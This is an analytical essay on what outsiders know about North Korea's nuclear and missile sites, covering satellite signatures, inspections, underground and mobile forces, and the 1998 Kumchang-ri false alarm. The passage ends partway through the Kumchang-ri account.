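# Intelligence gaps on hidden North Korean nuclear and missile sites

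## What outsiders know about North Korea's programme and how they learn it

North Korea, one of the world's most closed countries, makes nuclear weapons and the ballistic missiles that carry them. The programme includes uranium mines, reactors, enrichment plants, a nuclear test site at Punggye-ri and missile bases. Its best-known site is Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of the capital, Pyongyang. Foreign governments, private analysts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, have compiled lists of these sites, mostly from a distance. None has been able to show that its list is complete. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone trying to negotiate an end to the programme, because a deal has to specify what it covers, and a bigger problem for anyone considering bombing it.

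### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest step in building a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material, as the centrifuge specialists Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp wrote in Physics Today (2008). A country can use plutonium-239, which is made in a reactor, or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235.

To make plutonium, North Korea runs uranium fuel through a reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and then dissolves the used fuel in a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. Yongbyon has both kinds of facility, and both are hard to hide. A running reactor, for example, must release heat. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports a strong flow of water from the cooling system of a new light-water reactor at Yongbyon from October 2023. The flow alone could have been a test of the pumps, but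 during a cold spell that December the ice in the river melted and steam rose from the outflow, which showed that the water was warm. The agency concluded that the reactor had reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. Analysts call an observable trace like the warm water a signature.

The timing of reactor shutdowns is also a sign of plutonium production. Fuel that stays in a reactor for long builds up plutonium-240, which bomb-makers do not want. It makes up about 20 per cent of the plutonium in such fuel, against less than 7 per cent in weapons-grade material, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the research arm of the US Congress. To make weapons-grade plutonium, operators therefore have to stop the reactor and unload it early, and satellites can see the stops. The IAEA counted eleven stops of a few days each, and one of up to 26 days, at the older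 Yongbyon reactor in the year to August 2024. Outsiders can use such running times to estimate how much plutonium exists. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* put the stock in 2013 at 30 to 50 kilograms, enough for at least half a dozen weapons. It gave no estimate as definite for uranium, and found little detailed public information even on whether enrichment was succeeding.

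Uranium enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, reactor fuel needs a few per cent, and weapons usually use about 90. Uranium at 20 per cent or above is classed as highly enriched. The standard machine is the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Going from 0.7 to 90 per cent requires raising the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest about 1,250-fold, but a centrifuge's separation factor (the ratio in its enriched stream divided by the ratio in its waste stream) is only 1.2 to 1.5. Engineers therefore link the machines in a centrifuge cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas a little further. Even first-generation centrifuges reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, has a separation factor of 1.004 at best, so it takes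 far more stages and many large compressors.

Centrifuge plants are easy to hide because they use little power and leak very little gas. Wood and his co-authors, writing in Physics Today, put the power use of a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to that of a food-service business, and that of a diffusion plant at 10,000. The newest enrichment building at Yongbyon measures about 120 by 48 metres, according to *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). One floor of that size would draw a little under one megawatt if it were full of centrifuges, compared with nearly 58 megawatts for diffusion equipment. Infrared cameras cannot pick out the centrifuge plant. Its pipes mostly run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes, and no instrument can detect the leak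 from more than a few kilometres away. The Physics Today article concludes that it is "impractical to detect a covert plant whose location is not already known". Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

Both judgements concern finding a plant without a prior lead. Once someone has identified a suspect building, analysts can examine its power lines, cooling units, security wall and, before the roof goes on, its floor. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) found rows of pillars of the kind that would support a vibration-free floor in pictures of the new Yongbyon building under construction.

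### From the Agreed Framework to the end of inspections

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, and within a year the IAEA's board had reported it to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. In 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, promising to freeze its plutonium programme. That halted work on two larger reactors, which Robert Gallucci, one of the American negotiators, thought could have yielded material for about 30 weapons a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Deconstructed*. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from November 1994 to monitor the freeze. The deal began to collapse in October 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the inspectors left that December. They returned in July 2007 under a later agreement and left again in April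 2009. No inspector has worked in the country since. North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2017.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Outsiders now rely mainly on satellite images, which show construction, traffic, excavated rock, steam and warm water. Commercial companies sell images good enough for private analysts to compete with official analysts. In September 2026 the news service NK Pro reported an extension to the older enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and the head of the IAEA confirmed it two months later (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). Images cannot show what is under a roof or inside a hillside. The IAEA said in its 2024 report that without access it can confirm neither whether a facility is running nor what it is for. Analysts also have to decide where to look. They already watch Yongbyon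 constantly, but finding a site that looks like an ordinary factory in an ordinary town is a serious problem.

Purchasing records, such as invoices, customs files and seized cargo, can show that a programme exists, and sometimes its size, well before anyone finds a building. Reports in 2002 linked North Korea to Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market. Six years later, as Physics Today noted, no evidence of an actual plant had emerged. If Kemp is right about how little a country needs to import, a careful programme could leave hardly any purchasing records.

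Defectors can describe the inside of a site, who worked there and for what purpose. But their knowledge ends on the day they left, most saw only their own part of the site, and outsiders have few ways to check their accounts. These accounts are most useful when combined with other sources. For its 2018 survey of missile bases, CSIS combined satellite images with interviews with defectors and with officials from several countries, and estimated that there were roughly 15 to 20 bases. The range is wide partly because the North Korean army camouflages its bases, abandons some, builds others and moves units between them.

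Intercepted communications are the hardest source to assess from outside, because governments almost never publish them. In principle they can reveal orders, unit names and whether a site is busy, but not what people say if they keep off the radio or talk over buried cable. The United States keeps secret how well it intercepts them, but there is one public hint. *US intel chief* (Defense News, 2018) reports that General Robert Ashley, then director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2018 that North Korea was America's "hardest intelligence collection target".

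Only inspectors can take samples, count equipment, fix seals and compare what they measure with what the state has declared. The first inspections, in 1992, soon raised questions about how much plutonium North Korea had made in secret, according to the Congressional Research Service. But inspectors can do this work only at places they are allowed to enter. Under the Agreed Framework they monitored five frozen facilities, but not the enrichment effort that the United States alleged in 2002. The IAEA said in 2022 that North Korea had never answered its board's 2002 and 2003 requests for information about that effort.

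The last source is North Korea itself. PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* counts three occasions on which it has disclosed enrichment halls. The first was to visitors in 2010, and the most recent was in June 2026, when state media published photographs of the leader, Kim Jong Un, walking between rows of centrifuges, which satellites could not have photographed. The state newspaper did not give the hall's location, according to Davenport (2026) in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, and the IAEA had to identify it by matching the photographs to satellite images of a building at Yongbyon. Such publicity is good evidence of what the photographs show but poor evidence of anything else, because a government that wants to frighten its enemies chooses what to photograph.

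### The position in late 2026

The IAEA now names enrichment plants at two places. According to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026), the agency's report of 28 August 2026 lists two plants at Yongbyon, the newer with room for up to 28 cascades, and one at Kangson, near Pyongyang, where a new annex seems to have started up in January. By late October builders had also finished the outside of the extension to the older Yongbyon plant. News agencies list Kusong, a city in the north-west, as a third location, for example in The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The public evidence for Kusong is a South Korean minister's statement and some old reports, according to 38 North's *New Fabrication Buildings at Kusong Facility* (2026). The plutonium side of the programme is running as well.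 The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) mentions two working reactors and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon.

VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, estimates that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson could together make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year (cited in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New enrichment facility in North Korea*, 2026). This estimate of capacity covers only these known plants. If there is another at Kusong or elsewhere, the true capacity is higher, but there is no public basis for estimating by how much.

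### What it means to know a target

"Target knowledge" here means what an attacker knows about a site. This knowledge has levels, and what a bomb can do depends on which level the attacker has reached.

1. Existence: North Korea has a plant or a weapon of this kind somewhere. American officials had got this far with enrichment in 2002.
2. Location: the plant is in this building, or under this hill.
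3. Function: the building enriches uranium, and does not make aircraft parts.
4. Present contents: the centrifuges, warheads or missiles are in there now. A missile base can sit on every analyst's map while its mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire the missiles, are parked somewhere else.
5. Completeness: there are no other sites.

Outsiders do not have to learn a site's existence, location and function in that order. Purchasing records can show that a site exists but not where it is, while a satellite image can locate a large walled building without indicating what it is for.

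Completeness differs from the other four because it is a property of the list. One good look can settle whether a particular building exists, but inspecting known buildings, however often, cannot show that there are no unknown ones. The IAEA calls a declaration correct if what the state has listed is true, and complete if the state has listed everything. The agency has never been able to verify either for North Korea. The closest inspectors can come to testing completeness is to add up the uranium mined, the fuel burned and the plutonium separated, and see whether the totals agree. Work of this sort raised the questions about plutonium in 1992. From a mismatch, inspectors can tell that something is missing but not where it is. Even these checks require access to records and staff as well as to buildings, which the Security Council has demanded and North Korea has refused.

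A list of sites can include false alarms, which analysts wrongly judge to be part of the weapons programme, and it can leave out real parts of the programme, known as missed sites. The standard example of a false alarm is the tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni and Geumchang-ri), which American inspectors visited in 1999. CSIS still cites it as a reason not to call any North Korean facility nuclear before somebody has been inside.

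If analysts demand strong proof before they list a building, they will have few false alarms but miss more sites. Listing everything suspicious has the opposite effect. Centrifuges make both errors more likely because enrichment plants and ordinary factories can look alike. A visit can clear up a false alarm, but nobody can visit a site that hasn't been identified, so the number of recorded false alarms may be a very poor guide to how many sites are missing.

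### Undeclared, unknown to the public, unknown to intelligence agencies

In November 2018 CSIS announced that it had located 13 of an estimated 20 "undeclared" missile bases, including one at Sakkanmol, and some American media wrote of a "great deception" during disarmament talks. The South Korean president's office replied that intelligence agencies in Seoul and Washington had already been watching the bases with better satellites. It added that North Korea had broken no promise, because it had never signed an agreement requiring it to declare them, as Lee (2018) reported in *Secret missile sites?*. South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers the same about Sakkanmol, according to The Korea Times (2018). Joseph Bermudez of CSIS then told Jung (2018), in *North Korea's Sakkanmol missile base still of great threat*, that the report had used "undeclared" in a general sense, not as negotiators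 use it.

Negotiators call a site undeclared if the state has not listed it for a treaty partner or an inspecting body, whether or not outsiders know about it. North Korea has never declared the older enrichment plant at Yongbyon to the IAEA, yet it is among the most closely watched buildings in the country. Intelligence agencies were familiar with Sakkanmol when nearly all of the public had never heard of it. For an attacker, a missed site is one that the agencies themselves do not know about, and by definition nobody can point to a current example.

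The public record probably understates what the US and South Korean governments know, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. If information is missing from open sources, that is only weak evidence that the governments lack it too. When a government says it already knew about a newly publicised base, that does not establish whether it knows about all the others.

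## Underground facilities and mobile missiles

Outsiders can locate many North Korean sites, and perhaps identify their function, without knowing what is currently in them. A tunnel may hold a factory, a stock of warheads or nothing related to weapons, and a missile base may be empty when an attacker strikes it.

### Four kinds of protection

North Korea conceals, hardens, disperses and moves its weapons to protect them from air attack, often using all four methods at the same site.

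At the Sinpo shipyard, North Korea put up an awning over the dock where it keeps an experimental missile submarine, which hid the boat from ordinary satellite cameras. Radar images from a commercial satellite still showed the submarine and a test barge underneath, according to 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020).

Hardening helps a weapon survive a hit. At Sinpung-dong, a missile base 27 kilometres from the Chinese border, builders cut two concrete-reinforced shelters into a mountainside and covered them with soil and rock. CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* (2025) gives their size as about 35 by 17 metres. Crews can arm, fuel and check missiles inside.

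Dispersing weapons across many sites gives an attacker more targets to hit. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026), satellite images in July 2026 showed 21 new drive-through buildings, probably shelters for launch vehicles, near the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas.

A mobile missile can be moved before a bomb reaches its location. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range ballistic missiles.

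Hardening has probably lost the most value. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and about 90 per cent by 2017. The figures appear in the Belfer Center's summary of their research, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. A deep tunnel with several entrances is harder to destroy than a silo, but it is also becoming more vulnerable. As weapons become more accurate, a defender depends more on the attacker not knowing where to aim.

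### How many tunnels

The most quoted estimate of the number of underground facilities in North Korea is 11,000 to 14,000. *Exploring Possibilities* (Kim and Ham, 2018), a study for the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, attributes it to Joseph Bermudez, the CSIS analyst behind the missile-base studies.

This is one specialist's estimate of underground facilities in general, not a count of weapons sites. Kim and Ham cite a 2014 list by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, of 141 sites linked to missiles or to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The difference between Bermudez's low and high figures is about 20 times that number, so most of the tunnels must serve other purposes. Quinones (1998), a former North Korea desk officer at the US State Department who had made thirteen trips to the country, explained in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that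 the country's generals remember the American bombing of the Korean War and have put many factories and most military installations underground.

Kim and Ham calculated how many tunnels inspectors would have to visit to catch North Korea cheating. Suppose that ten of 14,000 facilities contain hidden warheads, that inspectors visit a random fraction *f*, and that they recognise a violation 90 per cent of the time when they are at the right place. Each of the ten then has a 0.9*f* chance of exposure, and the chance that all ten escape is roughly (1 − 0.9*f*)¹⁰. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, that figure must fall to 0.1, which means visiting about 23 per cent of the facilities, or 3,206 by Kim and Ham's calculation.

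Inspectors need to find only one store to prove cheating, but an attacker has to find all ten. On the same assumptions, even a search of all 14,000 facilities would identify all ten only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The model overstates the difficulty by assuming that facilities are chosen at random, since intelligence agencies would have some idea where to look first. But it also leaves out any tunnel missing from the list, which would make the task harder.

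### What digging gives away

Tunnelling is hard to hide while it is going on. Crews have to dump the rock they blast, so a spoil heap grows near the entrance, or portal. Trucks need a road to the portal. People and machines working inside need electricity and fresh air, which require power lines and ventilation openings. The openings may give off warmth or smoke.

Analysts can roughly estimate how much rock has been removed from a tunnel by the size of its spoil heap. The width of the portal limits what can go in, and the power supply limits what can run inside. Analysts can't determine the tunnel's purpose from any of these signatures. A power line is particularly unhelpful for identifying enrichment because centrifuges use so little electricity.

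Quinones saw how alike these projects look. While living at Yongbyon in 1995 and 1996, he often heard explosions inside a nearby mountain and could see the piles of rock growing. The North Korean workers said they heard nothing. He concluded that the army was blasting out bunkers for anti-aircraft units, since it was also putting anti-aircraft sites on the surrounding hills, but he had not seen inside. At the mountain resort of Myohyang-san, he found thousands of workers, huge heaps of crushed granite and scaffolding over the main entrance to another site. It was to be an exhibition hall for gifts to the country's leader, Kim Jong Il. Quinones published these observations during the alarm over Kumchang-ri, where American suspicions also began with a large excavation.

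The visible signs of a tunnel fade after construction ends. At Sinpung-dong, the builders dug the main tunnel between 2006 and 2014 and probably used much of the spoil to make ramps up to its two entrances. Trees and bushes have since grown around the openings, and CSIS found them increasingly hard to locate in commercial images. Analysts who suspect a valley hides a tunnel can check older images from when the rock was bare. Even so, CSIS could measure only the straight-line distance between the entrances, which is 258 metres. It thinks the tunnel is considerably longer and has side galleries, based on what is known about other large North Korean tunnels.

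Newer sensors may find tunnels that cameras miss. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper for a December 2023 symposium, Press mentions satellites that use interferometry to discover underground facilities. The technique compares radar images of the same ground to detect very small surface movements. It can reveal a cavity, but an attacker has to watch what goes in and out to learn what is inside. Press also lists instruments for this, including spectroscopy that identifies leaking vapours and ground sensors that detect vibration, sound or radiation from passing vehicles and sometimes identify their cargo. But someone has to place the ground sensors close to the site, and centrifuges leak very little vapour.

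An attacker could trap a launcher in a tunnel, at least for a while, by blocking the portals. Green and Long, two scholars of nuclear strategy, wrote in 2017 that underground facilities become highly vulnerable once American intelligence has found their entrances or exits. But the attacker would have to find every exit, and would first have to work out which of 11,000 or more tunnels to suspect.

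The publicly identified enrichment halls, at Yongbyon and Kangson, are above ground, possibly because an ordinary-looking building already hides a centrifuge plant well, while a tunnel would add a spoil heap and a portal that satellites could spot. But a tunnel would give better protection against bombs, and Kim and Ham think some of the underground facilities could house an enrichment line. The lack of a publicly known underground plant is only weak evidence that none exists, because a plant inside a hill is much harder to identify than one in a building.

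### The missile bases

The best public information on sites whose contents are uncertain comes from the CSIS series on North Korean missile bases. *Undeclared North Korea*, the series' overview page, reports that researchers have located 15 of an estimated 20 bases, two more than when the series began in 2018, and have described nine of them.

| Base | Location | Missiles that CSIS associates with it |
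|---|---|---|
| Sakkanmol | 85 km north of the DMZ | Short-range |
| Kal-gol | 52 km north of the DMZ | Short- or medium-range |
| Kumchon-ni (not Kumchang-ri) | 165 km north-east of Seoul | Medium-range |
| Sino-ri | 212 km north of the DMZ | Medium-range |
| Sangnam-ni | 250 km north of the DMZ | Intermediate-range |
| Yongnim | 65 km from China | Intermediate-range or intercontinental |
| Yusang-ni | 150 km north of the DMZ | Intercontinental, according to reports that CSIS treats with caution |
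| Hoejung-ni | 25 km from China | Intercontinental |
| Sinpung-dong | 27 km from China | Intercontinental |

The Sinpung-dong study's estimate of 15 to 20 covers maintenance, support, missile-storage and warhead-storage sites as well as bases. CSIS's *Changes at North Korean Missile Operating Bases*, from July 2024, calls the 15 to 20 sites "known". The number of operating bases that CSIS has not found could therefore be five, none, or more than five if the estimate is wrong.

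Sinpung-dong, the newest base in the series, shows how long a large base can stay out of public view. Construction began around 2004 and was generally complete by 2014, but the first detailed public study came out in August 2025. According to the study, Bermudez first heard the name in the 2010s, in conversation with defence and intelligence officials. This is consistent with South Korea's response in 2018 that intelligence agencies already knew about the bases.

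The base covers about 22 square kilometres of wooded valley, with a headquarters, barracks, warehouses, the two hardened shelters and the tunnel. Even with 35 satellite images, CSIS has no reliable information on the size or organisation of the unit there. It believes the unit has six to nine launchers for intercontinental missiles, either the Hwasong-15, the Hwasong-18 or a type not yet known. This estimate assumes a brigade with three firing battalions, based on the images, interviews and what is known of other North Korean units.

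Two earth-banked structures, each just over 20 metres long, puzzled the analysts even more. They first took the structures for tunnel entrances, then for shelters from which a launcher could fire at short notice without leaving the base. Neither has changed since 2014, and the analysts now accept that they may be unfinished warehouses. If they are launch shelters, a planner would want to hit them in the first minutes of a war.

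The missiles at a base can also change while the buildings stay the same. Sangnam-ni housed the Hwasong-10, which failed several flight tests in 2016. CSIS noted in 2019 that the army might have replaced that missile with the Hwasong-12.

### From the base to the launcher

Missile launchers are kept at bases but would normally fire from somewhere else. CSIS said in its first report, on Sakkanmol, that the bases are not launch facilities. It expects that in a crisis the launchers at Sinpung-dong would leave the base, meet special units bringing the warheads, and fire from sites the army has surveyed in advance. Such a site is usually just a flat roadside clearing, according to Live Science's *Satellite Images Reveal North Korea's Missile Program Is Very Much Alive*, and the truck can move to a second one after firing.

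An attacker who knows every base can therefore be sure of finding the launchers only if it strikes before they leave. A launcher that averages 30 kilometres an hour can be 15 kilometres away after half an hour. A circle of that radius covers about 700 square kilometres, more than 30 times the area of the Sinpung-dong base. The roads narrow the search, but the area grows as long as the launcher keeps driving.

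A moving launcher also creates signatures. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a nuclear missile needs guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew apart from the launch crew for safety. These groups have to communicate and meet, and drones, satellites, hacked security cameras and mobile phones could detect that activity. The meeting with the warhead crew may be the best chance to find a launcher that has left its base, if the attacker knows where to look.

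The number of launchers makes the search harder. Most of North Korea's shorter-range missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attacker who spots one usually cannot tell which it carries and has to treat them all as nuclear. In February 2026 the army presented Kim Jong Un with 50 new launchers for one such missile, the KN-25, according to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026). For intercontinental missiles, North Korea once depended on a small number of heavy logging vehicles from China. It can now build the launchers itself, according to the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea*.

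### Can radar and drones track the launchers?

In their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press made the best-known argument that mobile launchers are becoming more vulnerable. The American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Lieber and Press argued that a similar search would now be more successful, and they used North Korea as a test case.

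Their model starts from the road network. Heavy launchers mostly need roads, so the search can ignore most of the country. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, but each one passes over quickly. Drones can stay and watch from outside North Korean airspace or, if stealthy enough, from inside it. With a map of the roads and the positions of the sensors, analysts can calculate what share of the network is in view. The attacker must then process the data fast enough for a weapon to arrive before the launcher leaves.

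Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, called the geographical analysis impressive but thought it could lead readers to overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are. The original article acknowledges in a footnote that its results do not carry over directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. This limitation matters little for North Korea, because the model was built for a small country with few roads.

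The step from coverage to tracking is weaker. A sensor may have a road in view without anyone recognising the launcher among the other trucks. If the launcher enters a tunnel or a drive-through shelter between two satellite passes, the attacker has to work out whether it is still there. The share of roads in view is therefore an upper limit on the share where an attacker could track launchers, and the real figure could be much lower.

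Critics made a similar point in letters to the journal *Physics and Society* in 2018. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, of MIT, wrote that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in finding weapons without comparing them with what the side hiding the weapons could do in return, such as jamming sensors or attacking satellites. Saperstein, in the same set of letters, objected that missile submarines would survive any attack. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), also focused on American submarines. The submarine argument matters for the general theory but has little bearing on North Korea's truck-mounted missiles.

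Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures can work, but rich countries will find them easier than poor ones. A few decades ago, a mobile missile crew had little to fear deep inside its own territory. Now it has to time its moves around a growing number of radar satellites, look out for hidden ground sensors and guess what other surveillance it faces. Their answer is fair for North Korea, which is poor and whose main opponent has the best sensors in the world.

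Timing movements to avoid satellites is not very difficult. In *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem*, the analyst Scott LaFoy describes using free software and a home computer to predict when commercial camera satellites could see the port of Sinpo. North Korea seems to do something similar. An imagery analyst quoted in Dawn's *The eyes in the sky over North Korea* said that the country clearly knew the satellites' orbits and worked around them, and the article adds that North Korea also works at night and in bad weather. Radar can see through darkness and cloud. More satellites shorten the gaps between passes. Drones could close those gaps, but they see less from outside the border and may be shot down inside it.

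Later studies have not settled the matter. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis may leave countries unable to guarantee nuclear retaliation after a first strike. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats hiding and hunting as systems that evolve together, which makes it risky to project the progress of one side alone. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) found no comprehensive account of whether several kinds of sensor together could track a target over time and in all conditions. Press argued in 2023 that artificial intelligence was making it easier to pick launchers out of the background, but acknowledged a dispute over whether it could be just as useful for deception.

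Under a plan once called Kill Chain, South Korea would detect preparations for a North Korean launch and destroy the missiles with conventional weapons before they could be fired. It planned to spend about $28 billion on this and related capabilities, including missile defence, from 2020 to 2024. Bowers and Hiim, who studied the strategy in 2021, judged that success was far from assured and that North Korea was already adapting its forces. They still thought the plan could help deter an attack, because leaders in Pyongyang cannot be certain it would fail.

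The public evidence supports the claim that North Korean launchers are easier to find than Iraqi ones were in 1991. It doesn't show that anyone could find all of them at once, which a disarming strike would require. Lieber and Press themselves wrote in 2017 that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". The most relevant American systems are secret, a point Green and Long made about stealthy drones and ground sensors, so outsiders may underestimate how well the United States can find launchers.

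### What solid fuel changes

Many of North Korea's older missiles burn liquid fuel. Crews may have to fuel large ones shortly before launch, with fuel trucks standing by, so satellites and drones have more vehicles to detect and more time to detect them. Solid-fuel missiles, including North Korea's intercontinental Hwasong-18 and Hwasong-19, leave the factory with their propellant already inside.

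Solid fuel shortens the time a launcher must stay still in the open and reduces the size of its convoy. Mobile launchers had already cut warning time, which General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put at "a dozen minutes or so" in 2018, according to Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva*. Solid fuel offers less of an advantage where crews can fuel a liquid-fuel missile under cover, as CSIS believes they can in the shelters at Sinpung-dong.

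A solid-fuel launcher is still a very large vehicle that needs a suitable road, and it has to collect its warhead if the army stores warheads separately. North Korea could avoid that stop by keeping warheads on the missiles in peacetime. This would make the launchers harder to catch but increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

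## The false alarm at Kumchang-ri, 1998 to 2000

In the summer of 1998, some American intelligence analysts concluded that North Korea was building a secret plutonium plant inside a mountain near Kumchang-ri, a village in the north-west of the country. Nine months after the press reported their conclusion, an American team walked through the tunnels and found them empty.

Under the Agreed Framework, inspectors were watching the frozen plants at Yongbyon, so American intelligence agencies turned to the rest of the country. Torrey Froscher, who worked on North Korea at the CIA, describes in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019) how the agencies had to move from monitoring known buildings to searching unknown places for activity they only suspected.

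### What the satellites saw

Satellite pictures had shown tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri as early as 1989, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's site profile, *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. Suspicion grew when analysts worked out that the military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there. The crew was removing so much rock that some analysts thought the cavity could hold a reactor, a reprocessing plant or both. There were also dams, which could be used with a pipeline to provide the steady supply of cooling water a reactor needs.

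Claims in South Korea went further. The Federation of American Scientists page *Kumchangni* collects several of them. South Korean reports put the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt graphite reactor, and described a high-voltage fence around an artificial lake. In October 1998 an opposition lawmaker, Kim Deog-ryong, said the installations would eventually yield plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He cited the presence of elite engineers, the electric wiring and a dam as proof.

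All of this is consistent with a reactor, but a hydroelectric scheme also has dams, pipes, tunnels and power lines. The volume of excavated rock is also weak evidence of what is underground. A hall 100 metres long, 100 wide and 40 high has a volume of 400,000 cubic metres, the same as a corridor 16 kilometres long, five metres wide and five high. Both would leave spoil heaps of the same size, although a reactor might fit in the hall and certainly would not fit in the corridor.

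### The leak and the quarrel in Washington

On 17 August 1998 the New York Times reported that American agencies had found a huge underground complex, which they believed was the centrepiece of a revived weapons programme. According to the summary in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), officials expected the project to take another two to six years. They had no evidence that anyone had begun pouring cement for a reactor, so North Korea had not technically broken the Agreed Framework. Other officials disputed this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*. The United States bombed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, a suspected chemical weapons plant, that same month, but it asked to inspect the North Korean site.

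The first press reports wrongly placed the site in a mountainside 25 miles north-east of Yongbyon, while Kumchang-ri is to the north-west. By late November the Federation of American Scientists had added a correction to *Myohyang Mountains*, its page on the supposed site. The two sets of coordinates on the page are about 100 kilometres apart. The agencies presumably knew where their own pictures came from, but for weeks outsiders who tried to check the story were looking in the wrong place.

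The agencies disagreed about the purpose of the digging. Joel Wit, the State Department official who later led the inspection, recalls in *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea* (2019) that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, was almost alone in finding the evidence damning. The CIA and others thought it circumstantial. The journalist Mike Chinoy, quoted in The World (2016), said a former senior Clinton official had complained to him that the DIA misstated its certainty and dropped more of its caveats as its findings went to more senior officials. Chinoy's source is anonymous and was plainly still angry, but the charge is consistent with Wit's account.

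A week after the leak, however, the trade newsletter NuclearFuel, as summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998), reported that government offices asking about the site had learned that there was no hard information tying the excavation to any specific nuclear facility. One source said that DIA experts had tentatively concluded that the tunnels served an industrial or military purpose unrelated to the nuclear programme. If so, the DIA was divided, or it hardened its view later. Other officials thought the digging was so easy to spot that North Korea must have wanted the United States to find it, perhaps to get economic sanctions lifted.

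Froscher argues that the DIA made the error because it was already convinced that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed, as its director had told Congress in 1994. Analysts who are sure that a hidden plant exists will tend to see it in the next large excavation they find. North Korea has so many excavations that a few were likely to combine a dam, a large spoil heap and a crew with nuclear experience by chance. The general belief was not foolish, though, because North Korea did go on to pursue a bomb in secret by enriching uranium.

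### Quinones's doubts and Wit's reply

Quinones published his case against the story on 5 October 1998. He pointed out that tunnelling is ordinary in North Korea and argued that a satellite picture is not intelligence until somebody has interpreted it. A long white cylinder in a factory car park, for example, could be a gas tank or part of a missile. He thought the leak came from the losing side of a policy dispute among analysts over whether North Korea could become a responsible state. He suspected that one of the pessimists had gone to the press to frighten the public into demanding a harder line.

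He had also flown in a hired army helicopter very close to the area named in the newspapers, and had seen coal mines and factory towns but nothing unusual. There was a big tunnelling project 25 miles north-east of Yongbyon, at Unsan, where people have mined gold for about a century. The newspapers had the wrong location, so his flight is not evidence about Kumchang-ri, but his more general argument does not depend on it. He wanted a visit, and wrote that the time to start worrying would be if North Korea refused one.

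Wit, then on leave from the State Department, answered eight days later in *Discussion of NAPSNet Forum #21* (Kim, Cleveland and Wit, 1998). He took the reports more seriously because officials who supported engagement with North Korea seemed to believe them, and because the government had investigated and discounted earlier rumours of underground nuclear sites. He also objected to Quinones's remedy because, if construction had only just begun, inspectors would find "a big hole in the ground", which would prove nothing and help North Korea deny everything. He recommended visits at least once a year.

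### What North Korea got for letting Americans in

American envoys spent 12 hours in talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 and left without an agreement. North Korea had asked for $300 million and they had refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* adds that North Korea reportedly sought a million tons of food. Its officials first said the tunnels were for storing food, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. By March 1999 their chief negotiator was saying the site was not nuclear but had "sensitive national security purposes" (Nautilus Institute, 1999).

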